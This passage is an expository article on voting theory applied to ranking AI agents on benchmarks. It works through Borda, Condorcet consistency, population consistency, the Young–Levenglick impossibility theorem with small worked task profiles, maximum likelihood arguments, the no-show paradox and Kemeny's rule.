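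A more serious objection concerns clones, which are agents ranked next to each other in every ordering. Suppose a near-copy of B enters the pentathlon and finishes immediately behind B in every event. With four agents, Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and A now beats C by 10 to 9. This breaks their tie because A beat B more often than C did, and those wins now count twice. Elo ratings shift in the same direction, since every pair still meets equally often. Plurality has a different weakness, because a near-copy of A could take one of A's two first places and leave C the sole winner.

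Defenders of scoring rules can answer that population consistency concerns changes in the tasks, while clones change the list of agents. An evaluator can protect the scores from late entries by fixing that list before testing, or by admitting only one version of each model. This works for a company comparing four products, but it is harder for a public leaderboard, where developers submit many related models and someone has to decide which are copies. Choosing different points would not remove the problem. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild conditions, no rule that names winners can both satisfy population consistency and be immune to clones.

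## Why no rule that names winners can satisfy both

No rule that names winners among three or more agents can satisfy both Condorcet consistency and population consistency. Young and Levenglick proved this in a 1977 report, published as a journal article in 1978. The simplest known proof uses only nine tasks and simple addition. Immunity to clones is also incompatible with population consistency for these rules.

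### Margins add when sets merge

When an evaluator merges two sets of tasks, the margins add. If A leads B by 4 tasks to 2 on one set and trails by 1 to 2 on the other, A's margins are +2 and −1, and A leads by 1 on the merged set. Writing δ(x, y; P) for the margin of x over y on profile P:

δ(x, y; P + P′) = δ(x, y; P) + δ(x, y; P′)

The sum of two positive margins is positive, so a strong Condorcet winner on both sets is also one on the merged set. If the two sets have different strong Condorcet winners, a Condorcet rule names no common winner, so population consistency does not apply. A Condorcet rule can therefore violate population consistency only if at least one of the sets has no strong Condorcet winner.

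The word "strong" matters because a rule that chooses weak winners can violate reinforcement when there are ties. Young and Levenglick define a Condorcet rule as one that chooses all the weak Condorcet winners whenever there are any, and they remark that such a rule is always consistent on profiles that have one. This is false for reinforcement. The weak winners are A and B on the tasks ABC and BAC, and A and C on the tasks ACB and CBA. Only A wins on both pairs, so reinforcement requires A to be the only winner on all four tasks. But B ties 2 to 2 with both rivals on the four tasks, so B is also a weak winner. The example does not violate population consistency, since A still wins.

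### Nine tasks in two parts

Brandt and colleagues give a short proof that their former student Keyvan Kardel found. Suppose a benchmark has six coding tasks and three office tasks, with these results:

| Part | Orderings | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | ABC, ABC, BCA, BCA, CAB, CAB | 4–2 | 4–2 | 4–2 |
| Office work | ACB, ACB, CAB | 3–0 | 0–3 | 1–2 |
| Whole benchmark | All nine | 7–2 | 4–5 | 5–4 |

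The coding results form a cycle, so Condorcet consistency allows the rule to name any one or more of the agents as winners. Suppose that A is among them. On office work A beats both rivals, so it is the only winner. Population consistency then requires A to be among the winners on the whole benchmark. But C beats both A and B by 5 to 4 on the whole benchmark, so Condorcet consistency requires C to be the only winner.

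The rule might have named only B or only C on the coding tasks. In that case, a different set of office tasks leads to the same contradiction:

| A winner on coding | Office tasks | Only winner on office work | Only winner overall, by Condorcet consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ACB, ACB, CAB | A | C |
| B | BAC, BAC, ABC | B | A |
| C | CBA, CBA, BCA | C | B |

At least one row applies whatever the rule does with the coding tasks, so no way of breaking ties lets it satisfy both properties. This holds even if the tie-breaking favours certain agents or gives some tasks more influence than others, because the proof assumes neither neutrality nor anonymity.

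The same nine tasks also show that Condorcet consistency conflicts with the version of population consistency that Lanctot and colleagues use, which allows only common winners to win the merged set. A is the only common winner, but Condorcet consistency requires C to win overall.

The conflict arises because Condorcet consistency depends on the summed margins, while population consistency depends only on the names of each part's winners, without their margins. A may win the coding part despite losing to C there by 4 tasks to 2. A leads C by only 1 on office work, so C is ahead by 1 overall. C trails B by 2 on coding but beats it 3–0 on office work, so C is also ahead of B by 1 overall.

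On this benchmark, Copeland violates population consistency. It declares a three-way tie on coding and chooses A on office work, but chooses C overall. Borda violates Condorcet consistency. It also has a three-way tie on coding, at 6 points each, and A leads C by 5 to 4 on office work, so A wins overall by 11 points to 10 even though C beats both of its rivals.

The conflict remains under some weaker forms of population consistency. The proof uses the criterion only in a mild case, where an agent that already wins one set of tasks is given new tasks on which it beats every rival. Brandt and colleagues consider this a particularly compelling use of the criterion. Jimeno, García and Pérez (2011) weaken the criterion further in *Extensions of the Young and Levenglick result about the inconsistency of Condorcet*. They require a winner to remain a winner only when the added ballots are very favourable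 to it, and they still obtain impossibility results for Condorcet rules.

### Other cycles and more agents

The conflict doesn't depend on the perfect symmetry of the coding results above. Young and Levenglick's proof, based on a suggestion by Bengt Hansson, starts from any set of tasks that has no Condorcet winner, strong or weak.

Suppose such a set has n tasks and the rule names A among the winners. Some other agent C beats A by a margin of k. Let a second set contain n + k tasks that rank A first and C second, and n tasks that rank C first and A second, with all other agents below them in a fixed order. A beats C by k on this set and beats every other agent on every task, so A is the second set's strong Condorcet winner.

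We now merge the second set with two copies of the original. A wins each copy and the second set, so population consistency keeps A among the winners. But C beats A by a margin of 2k − k = k. C also beats every other agent, because it is ahead of them on all 2n + k new tasks and the two copies contain only 2n tasks. C is therefore the strong Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency requires C to be the only winner, which contradicts A being among the winners.

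If the original set is the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB, then n is 3 and k is 1. The two copies contribute six tasks and the second set contributes seven, for a total of 13. Kardel's version has nine tasks because three new ones are enough to put C ahead of B.

Adding more agents doesn't remove the conflict either. *Voting Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, 2025) extends the nine-task proof by ranking the extra agents below A, B and C on every coding task, always in the same order. A perverse rule might name one of them, say D, as a winner on coding. Adding three tasks that all give the ordering D, A, B, C excludes this. D is the only winner on those three, so if it also won on coding, it would have to win on all nine tasks combined. But A beats D 6 to 3, beats B 7 to 2 and beats C 5 to 4, so D cannot win. The coding winner must therefore be A, B or C, and the original proof applies.

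### The pentathlon needs only five

Brandt and colleagues use the pentathlon to prove that no anonymous and neutral rule, meaning one that treats all tasks alike and all agents alike, can satisfy both criteria. We can split the five events into the cycle ABC, CAB, BCA (events 1, 4 and 5) and the pair ACB, CAB (events 2 and 3), and suppose that such a rule does satisfy both.

The agents are symmetric in the cycle, so all three must tie, as with HELM's metrics. Swapping the names A and C in the pair gives the same two orderings, so either both win or neither does.

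If neither A nor C won on events 2 and 3 together, B would have to be the winner. B is last in both events, but neither criterion directly excludes an agent for coming last, so ruling B out takes a separate argument. Suppose B did win on the pair. B is also the only winner of event 5, BCA, because an agent that comes first on a single task beats every rival there. Population consistency would then make B a winner on all three events together. But C beats both A and B by 2 to 1 on those events, so Condorcet consistency makes C the only winner. B therefore cannot win on events 2 and 3, and the winners there are A and C.

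A and C win both parts, so reinforcement makes them the winners of the whole pentathlon, while Condorcet consistency makes C the only winner. Population consistency is enough for the contradiction, since it keeps A among the winners.

### No choice of points avoids it

No scoring rule always puts the Condorcet winner first, whatever points it uses. The pentathlon is a counterexample because A and C have identical records and so tie under any set of points, including a second set used to break the tie.

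This gives another proof of the conflict when combined with Young's 1975 theorem, which shows that anonymous and neutral rules can satisfy reinforcement in no other way. That proof assumes an unlimited supply of tasks, while the direct proof needs five.

Some scoring rules remain Condorcet consistent for more tasks than others. Plurality fails Condorcet consistency on three tasks with rankings ABC, BAC and CAB, where A beats both rivals by 2 to 1 but each agent has one first place. Borda fails it on ABC, ABC and BCA, where A again beats both rivals by 2 to 1 but ties with B on 4 points. Giving 3, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place avoids both failures. Brandt reports that with three agents this rule satisfies Condorcet consistency for up to four tasks. For up to six tasks, it is the only non-trivial scoring rule that always includes the Condorcet winner among its winners.

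With seven tasks, that weaker guarantee also fails. In a profile that Peter Fishburn published in 1984, three tasks have the ordering ABC, two have BCA, one has BAC and one has CAB. A beats both rivals by 4 to 3. A and B have three first places each, but B has three second places to A's two. B therefore wins alone under any scoring that gives fewer points for each lower place. With 3, 1 and 0 points, for example, B gets 12 and A gets 11.

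Plurality still ties A with B on those seven tasks, but it fails Condorcet consistency in the eleven-task example given earlier (four ABC, three BCA, two BAC and two CAB). A is the Condorcet winner there, but B wins alone under every ordinary scoring rule, including plurality.

The gaps between A and B in the rankings explain this. On all six tasks where A is ahead of B, the two are in adjacent places. On three of the five where B is ahead of A, C is between them, so B is two places ahead. The extra place counts in B's favour under Borda but doesn't affect the majority comparison. In the pentathlon, an evaluator could use Borda and then break the tie in favour of C, which beat A head to head. Here there is no tie, so choosing the head-to-head winner would mean overruling the points.

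Condorcet gave an example of this kind in 1785, using 81 voters, for scoring rules whose points strictly decrease from each rank to the next. Hervé Moulin found one with 17 voters that also covers plurality, and suggested that it was the smallest possible. Christian Stricker, whom Brandt and colleagues credit, later computed the version with 11 voters, which is the smallest possible.

### How few tasks are enough

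In a lecture in June 2022, Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters at which Condorcet consistency and reinforcement conflict. The known proof used 13. For three agents, Brandt and colleagues found the exact numbers, which depend on what else the evaluator assumes:

| Required besides Condorcet consistency | Smallest number of tasks with a conflict | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Population consistency | 9 | By hand |
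| Reinforcement | 8 | By computer |
| Reinforcement and anonymity | 8 | By hand |
| Reinforcement, anonymity and neutrality | 5 | By hand |

Each number is the total count of tasks in the merged set. The last row also holds if population consistency replaces reinforcement, because the five-task argument uses only population consistency.

For the second row, the researchers used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all be true together. Each of eight possible tasks can be absent or give any of six orderings, so there are more than five million profiles. The solver established a contradiction using only a selection of these. The proofs the researchers could extract involve hundreds or thousands of profiles, and they have no human-readable version.

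With anonymity, the eight-task proof is short. Suppose A is among the winners on the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB; if it isn't, rename the agents. Consider two sets of four tasks:

- Set 1: ABC, ACB, CAB, CAB (the first four events of the pentathlon)
- Set 2: ACB, ACB, BCA, CAB

1. Merging either set with the cycle gives seven tasks on which C beats both rivals by 4 to 3. A therefore cannot win either set, because it would then have to win the seven tasks as well.
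2. Merging either set with the single task BCA gives five tasks on which C beats both rivals by 3 to 2. B wins BCA, so by the same reasoning B cannot win either set.
3. C is therefore the only winner on both sets, and reinforcement makes it the only winner on all eight tasks.
4. The same eight tasks can also be divided into the cycle and a set of five, with three ACB and two CAB. A beats C by 3 to 2 on the five and B by 5 to 0, so A wins both parts and must win the eight tasks. This contradicts step 3.

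On the eight tasks, A and C tie 4 to 4 and both beat B. Population consistency would allow both A and C to win, so this proof requires reinforcement, which produces a conflict one task earlier.

To show that the numbers cannot be lower, Brandt and colleagues give rules that work just below them. For seven tasks with reinforcement, or eight with population consistency, they construct an artificial rule that an evaluator would have no other reason to use. It starts from the agents whose worst margin is highest, which with three agents are the winners under ranked pairs and Schulze. It then breaks ties with specially computed points that depend on the agents' names. For example, first place is worth 18 points to B in the ordering BAC but only 7 in BCA.

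With anonymity and neutrality, a few more natural rules satisfy reinforcement for up to four tasks. One is Black's rule, which chooses the strong Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Ranked pairs and Schulze fail at four tasks. The cycle ABC, BCA, CAB and the single task ACB have only A as a common winner. When they are merged, A beats B by 3 to 1 but the other two pairs tie, so both rules return A and C. This violates reinforcement but not population consistency, because A remains a winner.

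Few evaluators could avoid the conflict by using a small benchmark. Even the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index would be enough for it to arise if each counted as one vote.

### What the theorem does not cover

With only two agents, the two properties do not conflict. Choosing the agent that is ahead on more tasks, and declaring a tie if neither is, satisfies Condorcet consistency by definition. It also satisfies reinforcement because the margins add when two sets of tasks are combined. A company that is only deciding whether to replace its current model with one rival can therefore use a rule that has both properties.

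The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that return probabilities, or to rules that return whole rankings if the evaluator requires consistency of the ranking instead of the winner.

The theorem proves that conflicts exist, but it does not establish how often they occur in evaluation data. A Condorcet rule violates population consistency on some possible pair of task sets, but it may satisfy it on every pair that an evaluator merges. Likewise, a scoring rule may choose the Condorcet winner on every benchmark where the evaluator uses it.

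## Arguments for putting one criterion first

An evaluator who has to give up one criterion needs a reason to keep the other. In the pentathlon, the choice depends on whether three of the five events should count.

### Does a balanced cycle carry information?

Events 1, 4 and 5 gave the orderings ABC, CAB and BCA, so each agent came first once, second once and third once.

| Events | A against B | B against C | C against A |
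|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 4–1 | 2–3 | 3–2 |
| The cycle (1, 4 and 5) | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| The other two (2 and 3) | 2–0 | 0–2 | 1–1 |

C beats A head to head only because of the cycle. Without it, the two tie, so C is no longer a strong Condorcet winner. Under Borda, A and C tie with or without the cycle, because the cycle gives every agent three points.

The mathematician Donald Saari argues that such a cycle should not affect the result. In *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999), he splits any set of orderings of three candidates into parts, one of which is purely cyclic. The size of the cyclic part is the average of the three margins taken round the cycle. In the pentathlon, A leads B by 3, B leads C by −1 and C leads A by 1, so the average is 1. Subtracting it from each margin leaves 2, −2 and 0, which are the combined margins on events 2 and 3. With the cyclic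 part removed, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C.

Saari proves that every difference between the Borda ranking and the majority comparisons comes from the cyclic part, and concludes that the Condorcet winner "must be held suspect". He even turns Condorcet's own 81-voter example against him. Brandt and colleagues list its orderings:

| | ABC | BCA | CAB | ACB | CBA | BAC |
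|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 30 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| After removing the cycles | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

On 81 ballots, A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B wins under any scoring rule that gives fewer points for each lower place. Condorcet took this as a fault in such rules. But the ballots include ten copies of the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB and one copy of the reverse cycle ACB, CBA, BAC. Without those 33 ballots, B beats A by 28 to 20.

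Saari's argument assumes that a balanced cycle is a tie and that removing a tied set of ballots should not change the result. A defender of Condorcet consistency can accept the first premise, since Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze all return a tie on such a cycle. The dispute is about the second premise, which is a special case of reinforcement. If every agent wins on the cycle, the winners it has in common with any other set of ballots are all the winners of that other set, and reinforcement makes them the winners of the two sets combined. Someone who doubts reinforcement therefore has no independent reason to accept the second premise.

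In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, the philosopher Mathias Risse (2005) defends Condorcet's side. He agrees that two opposite orderings, such as ABC and CBA, cancel, because removing them takes one vote from each side of every pair. Removing a cycle, however, takes two votes from one side of each pair and one from the other. In the pentathlon, it removes two of C's three wins over A but only one of A's two wins over C.

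Whether that loss matters depends on what the evaluator is trying to measure. In *Old rockers*, Villar shows that Borda and Copeland's rule, which he takes as the Condorcet method, apply the same procedure to different data. Borda adds up an agent's wins in the individual orderings, while Copeland's rule adds up its majority verdicts. A cycle does not affect how agents compare on their individual totals, but it can change the majority verdicts. Risse concludes that both approaches are reasonable, and that it is a fallacy to reject one for violating a condition that is plausible only to supporters of the other.

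Saari also argues that majority comparisons ignore that each voter has a consistent ordering. The three 2–1 results in the cycle could equally have come from one voter with the ballot ABC, one with CBA, and a third who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The two opposite ballots cancel, leaving only the inconsistent voter, so a cyclic result is appropriate for this group. In Saari's view, majority voting treats three consistent voters as if they were this group.

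Risse replies that the confusion cannot arise when everyone submits an ordering, which Borda also requires. Saari (2006) points out in a rejoinder, *Which is better*, that Borda scores can be calculated from pairwise totals alone, so Borda also works with inconsistent voters and treats their cycles as ties. But this weakens the original complaint, because it means Borda can't distinguish the two groups of voters either and returns a tie for both.

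Whether an evaluator should treat a cycle as evidence depends on which agents might be chosen. If a company may have to choose between A and C alone, the cycle is useful evidence, because C did better than A on two of the cycle's three tasks. If the three agents are a fixed field competing for one title, the cycle helps and hurts each equally, so it is reasonable to treat it as a tie.

### Are tasks noisy readings of one quality?

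Another argument for population consistency comes from statistics. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012; first presented in 2005) distinguishes two views of voting. On the first view, voters want different things and the rule finds a compromise. On the second, some candidates really are better, and each ballot is an imperfect judgment of which ones are. On the second view, it makes sense to choose the maximum likelihood estimate, the answer that would make the observed ballots most probable.

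Suppose that one agent is truly the best, and that once we know which one it is, the results on different tasks are independent. Let P(V | x) be the probability of the results V if x is the best agent. For two separate sets of results, V₁ and V₂, independence means that

P(V₁ + V₂ | x) = P(V₁ | x) × P(V₂ | x)

If A maximizes both P(V₁ | x) and P(V₂ | x), it also maximizes their product. An agent that is most likely to be the best on each set is therefore most likely to be the best on the merged set, as population consistency requires. Since no Condorcet rule satisfies population consistency with three or more agents, no Condorcet rule can be a maximum likelihood estimator of the best agent under these assumptions. Conitzer and Sandholm also assume that all tasks are equally reliable, but this step requires only independence.

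Scoring rules pass the test. Conitzer and Sandholm assume that each ordering has probability proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points it gives the best agent. The product over all tasks is then proportional to 2 raised to that agent's total points, so the agent with the highest total is the most likely to be best. For Borda with three agents, the best agent comes first, second and last in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. For plurality the ratio is 2 to 1 to 1, so the best agent is as likely to come last as second. An evaluator who finds that implausible has a reason to avoid plurality.

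The same proof applies when the unknown truth is a whole ranking, so a rule that returns rankings can fail it too. Conitzer and Sandholm show this for Copeland and ranked pairs. The margins below follow the pattern of their example for ranked pairs:

| Tasks | A over B | A over C | B over C | B over D | C over D | D over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Set 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
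| Merged | 10 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 12 |

On each set, ranked pairs rejects D's win over A, because larger victories already place A above D, and returns the ranking ABCD. On the merged set, D's win over A is among the largest. Ranked pairs accepts it along with the wins of B and C over D, then rejects A's wins over B and C. The merged ranking is BCDA, so A falls from first to last even though both sets gave the same ranking.

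The statistical argument depends on test results being independent. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that without this assumption, any rule is a maximum likelihood estimate under some model of the results. One such model gives zero probability to results on which the rule would give the wrong answer. That is absurd, but less artificial kinds of dependence can also justify a reversal, in which two results that each favor A together favor B. Suppose each of two tests puts A ahead 60% of the time if A is better and 50% of the time if B is better. A lead for A on either test is then evidence for A. But if both tests put A ahead 20% of the time when A is better and 50% of the time when B is better, leads for A on both tests are together evidence for B.

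Tests can have much more in common than which agent is best. On HumanEvalFix, one pattern of strong and weak results accounted for most of the variation among the systems. This pattern could reflect general coding ability, in which case the tasks may be independent measurements of it. It could also reflect something incidental, such as familiarity with one style of question, in which case the 164 tasks provide much less evidence than 164 independent measurements would.

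### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest winner

Condorcet treated votes as evidence about a true, complete ranking of the candidates. In his model, each voter compares each pair of candidates correctly with the same probability, which is more than one half, and all the comparisons are independent. In 1988 H. P. Young showed that the most likely ranking under this model is the one that agrees with the most individual comparisons, which is the ranking that Kemeny's rule chooses. He also showed that the candidate most likely to be best is not always at the top of that ranking.

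The eleven tasks on which every ordinary scoring rule passes over the Condorcet winner (four ABC, three BCA, two BAC and two CAB) are an example. Each task makes three comparisons, for a total of 33. The ranking ABC agrees with 21 of them, BAC with 20, BCA with 19, and the other three rankings with 14 or fewer. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand and p is 0.6, their probabilities are:

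| True ranking | Probability | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 45% | A |
| BAC | 30% | B |
| BCA | 20% | B |
| ACB | 3% | A |
| CAB or CBA | 3% | C |

ABC is the most likely ranking, but B is slightly more likely than A to be the best agent, by 50% to 47%, because two fairly likely rankings put B first. A overtakes B when p is about 0.61, and when p is 0.7, A is more likely to be the best agent, by 62% to 38%.

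Risse notes that when p is close to one half, the agent most likely to be best is the Borda winner. Each extra agreement then adds almost the same small amount to a ranking's probability. The probability that A is best is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings with A on top. In that sum, comparisons among the other agents cancel because each appears in both directions equally often, which leaves only A's own wins, or its Borda points. When p is close to one, the most likely ranking is more probable than all the others combined, so its top agent is also the most likely to be best.

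Condorcet's model thus supports Borda when tasks are barely informative and a Condorcet rule when they are reliable. It also shows that independent tasks do not always justify population consistency. The nine-task benchmark that proved the conflict, with six coding tasks and three office tasks, gives these probabilities when p is 0.7:

| Most likely best agent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 33% | 33% | 33% |
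| Office work | 70% | 1% | 30% |
| Whole benchmark | 37% | 1% | 62% |

A ties for first on coding and leads on office work, but C is the agent most likely to be best overall. The coding results suggest that the true ranking is ABC, BCA or CAB, with all three equally likely. The office results suggest that B is last, which leaves ACB or CAB. Only CAB, which ranks C first, fits both sets of results.

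The earlier proof doesn't apply because it assumes that tasks are independent once we know the best agent. Here they are independent only once we know the whole ranking. Even if we know that A is the best agent, results on every task still depend on whether B is better than C. An evaluator who believes that all the agents differ in ability should therefore expect this dependence between tasks, which makes the statistical argument for population consistency of winners much weaker.

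Condorcet's model assumes that every comparison is equally reliable, which is doubtful because it should usually be easier for a task to separate a strong agent from a weak one than from another strong one. The model also treats the three comparisons within a task as independent, although one failure by A can put A behind both B and C.

All these arguments depend on there being one true order to discover. That is most plausible for repeated runs of the same test, or for questions drawn at random from a large pool that measures one ability. It is less plausible for a fixed list of different abilities. If A is better at coding and B is better at translation, neither result is an error, and more data will not remove the disagreement. A benchmark as varied as FinanceAgent is closer to a list of different abilities.

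When the list of tasks is fixed, an evaluator can still defend population consistency, but only by claiming that an agent's value is the sum of its values on the separate tasks. That claim is about what the evaluator wants and does not depend on a theory of errors. An evaluator who instead wants an agent that beats each rival on most of the tasks has a reason to choose the Condorcet winner.

### Can a good result hurt the leader?

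In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that, with four or more candidates, every Condorcet rule that always names one winner sometimes gives a voter a better result for staying home. This problem, called the *no-show paradox*, does not involve merging two large sets. Moulin's proof used 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues report that a later proof uses only 12, the fewest possible.

The no-show paradox has an exact counterpart in evaluation, even though tasks have no preferences and cannot choose to abstain. Adding a task on which agent A finishes ahead of agent B can move first place from A to B. This never happens under scoring rules, because A gets at least as many points from the new task as B does.

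The paradox can be avoided with three agents. The *maximin* rule compares each agent's worst margin against any rival and chooses the agent for which this number is highest. Suppose A is the maximin winner among three agents and the evaluator adds one task:

1. If A comes first on the new task, all its margins rise by 1. No rival's worst margin can rise by more than 1, so A still wins.
2. If A comes second, the agent in last place loses 1 from each of its margins. A's worst margin falls by at most 1, so the agent in last place cannot overtake it.
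3. If A comes last, any agent that replaces it was ahead of it on the new task.

If the evaluator breaks ties by a fixed order of the agents, the new task cannot replace A with an agent that finished behind it.

Brandt and colleagues prove that, for three agents, any Condorcet rule that avoids the paradox and gives the same result when the evaluator duplicates every task must choose its winners from among the maximin winners. For example, Copeland declares a three-way tie on the nine-task cycle with four ABC, three BCA and two CAB. If the evaluator adds four tasks that all give CBA, B beats both A and C by 1 and becomes the only winner, so C loses its share of first place even though it came first on all four new tasks. The same would happen under any Condorcet rule that named C as a winner on the original nine. A rule that named B would have a similar problem, because adding two tasks with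 the ordering BAC makes A the Condorcet winner. To avoid the paradox, a Condorcet rule must therefore choose only A on the original nine tasks. A is the maximin winner, with a worst margin of −1.

With four agents, the argument for the middle case breaks down. Suppose seven tasks give the orderings BDAC, BDAC, CBDA, CBDA, ACBD, ACBD and ACDB, and the evaluator then adds two tasks that both give DABC:

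| Worst margin | A | B | C | D | Maximin winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks | −1 | −3 | −3 | −5 | A |
| Nine tasks | −3 | −1 | −5 | −3 | B |

A finished ahead of B on both new tasks and now beats B head to head by 5 to 4, but B has replaced A as the winner. This happened because D finished ahead of A, which increased A's worst defeat from 1 to 3, and C finished behind B, which reduced B's worst defeat from 3 to 1. It can't happen with only three agents, because it requires one agent above the leader and another below the challenger.

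One part of the guarantee holds for any number of agents. The argument for a task on which A comes first works with more than three agents, so under maximin, a leading agent always keeps its lead when a task on which it comes first is added. Brandt and colleagues call this property *positive involvement*. Population consistency implies it for any rule that, given a single task, chooses the agent placed first on it. Maximin therefore retains positive involvement while always choosing the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

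In elections, the main objection to the no-show paradox is that it gives some people a reason not to vote. That objection does not apply to a company that runs a fixed set of tests on four agents. The company can also reply that the new tasks in the example tested all four agents. They showed that D was stronger against A, and C weaker against B, than the first seven tasks had suggested. If the company judges each agent by its worst comparison with a rival, those results are relevant to the choice between A and B.

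The objection is stronger for a public leaderboard that accepts new results over time, because developers can often choose which tests to run and which results to publish. In the example, A's developer would keep first place by withholding two results on which A beat B, and B's developer would gain by publishing them. An evaluator who can't control what developers submit has a good reason to prefer a scoring rule. An evaluator who insists on choosing the Condorcet winner can use maximin, which at least guarantees that an agent never loses first place because its developer reported a task on which it came first.

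## Rankings: how Kemeny's rule meets both demands

An evaluator who publishes a whole ranking instead of just a winner can satisfy both criteria, provided both are applied to rankings. The rule that satisfies them is Kemeny's, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959.

Kemeny's rule compares every possible ranking of the agents with the task orderings, one pair of agents at a time. A ranking gets a point whenever it puts a pair in the same order as a task does, and the ranking with the most points wins. In the pentathlon, CAB gets 3 points for putting C above A, 3 for C above B and 4 for A above B. Lanctot and colleagues list all six totals:

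| Ranking | CAB | ACB | ABC | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | **10** | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Five events with three pairs each make 15 comparisons, so CAB disagrees with only five. The number of pairs on which two rankings disagree is their *Kendall-tau distance*. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to the tasks' rankings.

A ranking loses points for each majority it contradicts, equal to that majority's margin. CAB contradicts none, while ACB contradicts C's win over A, which had a margin of 1, so ACB scores one point less. In a cycle of three agents, every ranking must contradict at least one majority, so Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts only the narrowest, as ranked pairs and Schulze do.

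### Both criteria, restated

For rankings, reinforcement requires that if two separate sets of tasks have at least one chosen ranking in common, the rankings chosen on the merged set are exactly the common ones. Kemeny's rule satisfies this for the same reason that scoring rules satisfy reinforcement for agents. It gives points to rankings instead of agents, and each ranking's points add up when the sets merge.

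Ranked pairs fails this test. In the four-agent example given earlier, it returned ABCD on each of two sets but BCDA on the merged set. Kemeny's rule returns ABCD on all three. On the merged set, ABCD contradicts only D's win over A, which has a margin of 12. BCDA contradicts A's wins over B and C, which have margins of 10 and 8, for a total of 18. Ranked pairs processes the victories one at a time, so it doesn't compare these totals.

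The ranking form of the Condorcet condition, which Young and Levenglick introduced, concerns agents in neighbouring places:

- If x beats y, no chosen ranking puts y immediately above x.
- If x and y tie, exchanging them wherever they are neighbours in a chosen ranking gives another chosen ranking.

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes its agreement on that pair only. If a ranking places y immediately above x although x beats y, swapping them raises the total, so the original ranking did not have the highest total. If x and y tie, swapping them leaves the total unchanged. Kemeny's rule therefore meets both parts of the condition.

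The condition can apply only to neighbours in the ranking because no ranking can agree with every majority in a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then ABC, BCA and CAB all satisfy the condition, although each goes against one majority. A strong Condorcet winner must still come first, since any agent ranked immediately above the winner would have lost to it. In the pentathlon, CAB is the only ranking that satisfies the condition.

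*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) credits Young and Levenglick with the theorem that, among neutral rules that return rankings, only Kemeny's satisfies both reinforcement and this condition. Their framework also assumes anonymity. Their abstract also lists the Pareto property, which requires an agent that is ahead of another on every task to rank above it.

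### How much depends on the neighbours

The uniqueness result requires more than putting a Condorcet winner first. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) report in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* that Baldwin's rule, like Kemeny's, satisfies reinforcement for rankings and puts a strong Condorcet winner first. Baldwin's rule gives last place to the agent with the fewest Borda points, removes it, recalculates the points and repeats until every place is filled.

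The two rules can differ below first place. Suppose three tasks give ACB and two give BAC. C has 3 Borda points, B has 4 and A has 8, so Baldwin's rule puts C last and then ranks A above B, giving ABC. But C beats B by 3 to 2, and three of the five tasks gave ACB. Kemeny's rule returns ACB, which has 11 agreements to 10 for ABC.

Reinforcement alone narrows the choice of rule even less. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) characterises a rule that squares each task's distance before adding and also satisfies reinforcement. It also returns ABC on those five tasks, because the squared distances add up to less when a ranking is one pair away from all five than when it is two pairs away from two. The squared rule can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. If three tasks give ABC and two give BCA, A beats both rivals by 3 to 2, but the rule returns BAC.

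These criteria therefore give an evaluator who cares only about first place no reason to prefer Kemeny's rule to Baldwin's. They do favor Kemeny's rule for an evaluator who publishes the full ranking, and Boehmer and colleagues mention a further reason, due to Young in 1988. Under Kemeny's rule, removing the agent in first or last place never changes the order of the others, so if the top model is unavailable, a buyer can choose the one ranked second.

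### The same winner on two different rankings

Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement for rankings, but Lanctot and colleagues mark it as failing population consistency. Their definition concerns agreement on a winning agent, not on a ranking, so applying it to Kemeny's rule requires a way to get winners from rankings. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls an agent a Kemeny winner if it comes first in at least one of the rankings the rule chooses.

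The nine tasks that proved the conflict between the criteria show the difference:

| Ranking | Coding (six tasks) | Office work (three tasks) | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | **10** | 5 | 15 |
| BCA | **10** | 1 | 11 |
| CAB | **10** | 7 | **17** |
| ACB | 8 | **8** | 16 |
| BAC | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| CBA | 8 | 4 | 12 |

On coding, the rule returns ABC, BCA and CAB, so all three agents are winners. On office work, it returns ACB, so only A wins. A wins on both parts, but the parts have no ranking in common. Reinforcement for rankings therefore requires nothing here, and C can come first on the whole benchmark, as Condorcet consistency requires. Boehmer and colleagues note that Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement but fails "reinforcement at the top", which requires an agent that comes first on both parts to come first on the whole. It also fails the matching requirement for last place.

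The reversal doesn't depend on a tie. Suppose an evaluator publishes two rounds:

| | Orderings | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Four ABC, three BCA, three CAB | ABC |
| Round 2 | Three ACB, two CAB | ACB |
| Both rounds | All fifteen | CAB |

A is the sole leader in both rounds, but when the evaluator combines the rounds, C beats both rivals by 8 to 7. The rule's consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent ranked first in both rounds will stay first in the combined ranking. The two rankings differed only in second and third place, but that was enough for the criterion not to apply. On a leaderboard of ten agents, a swap between ninth and tenth place would have the same effect.

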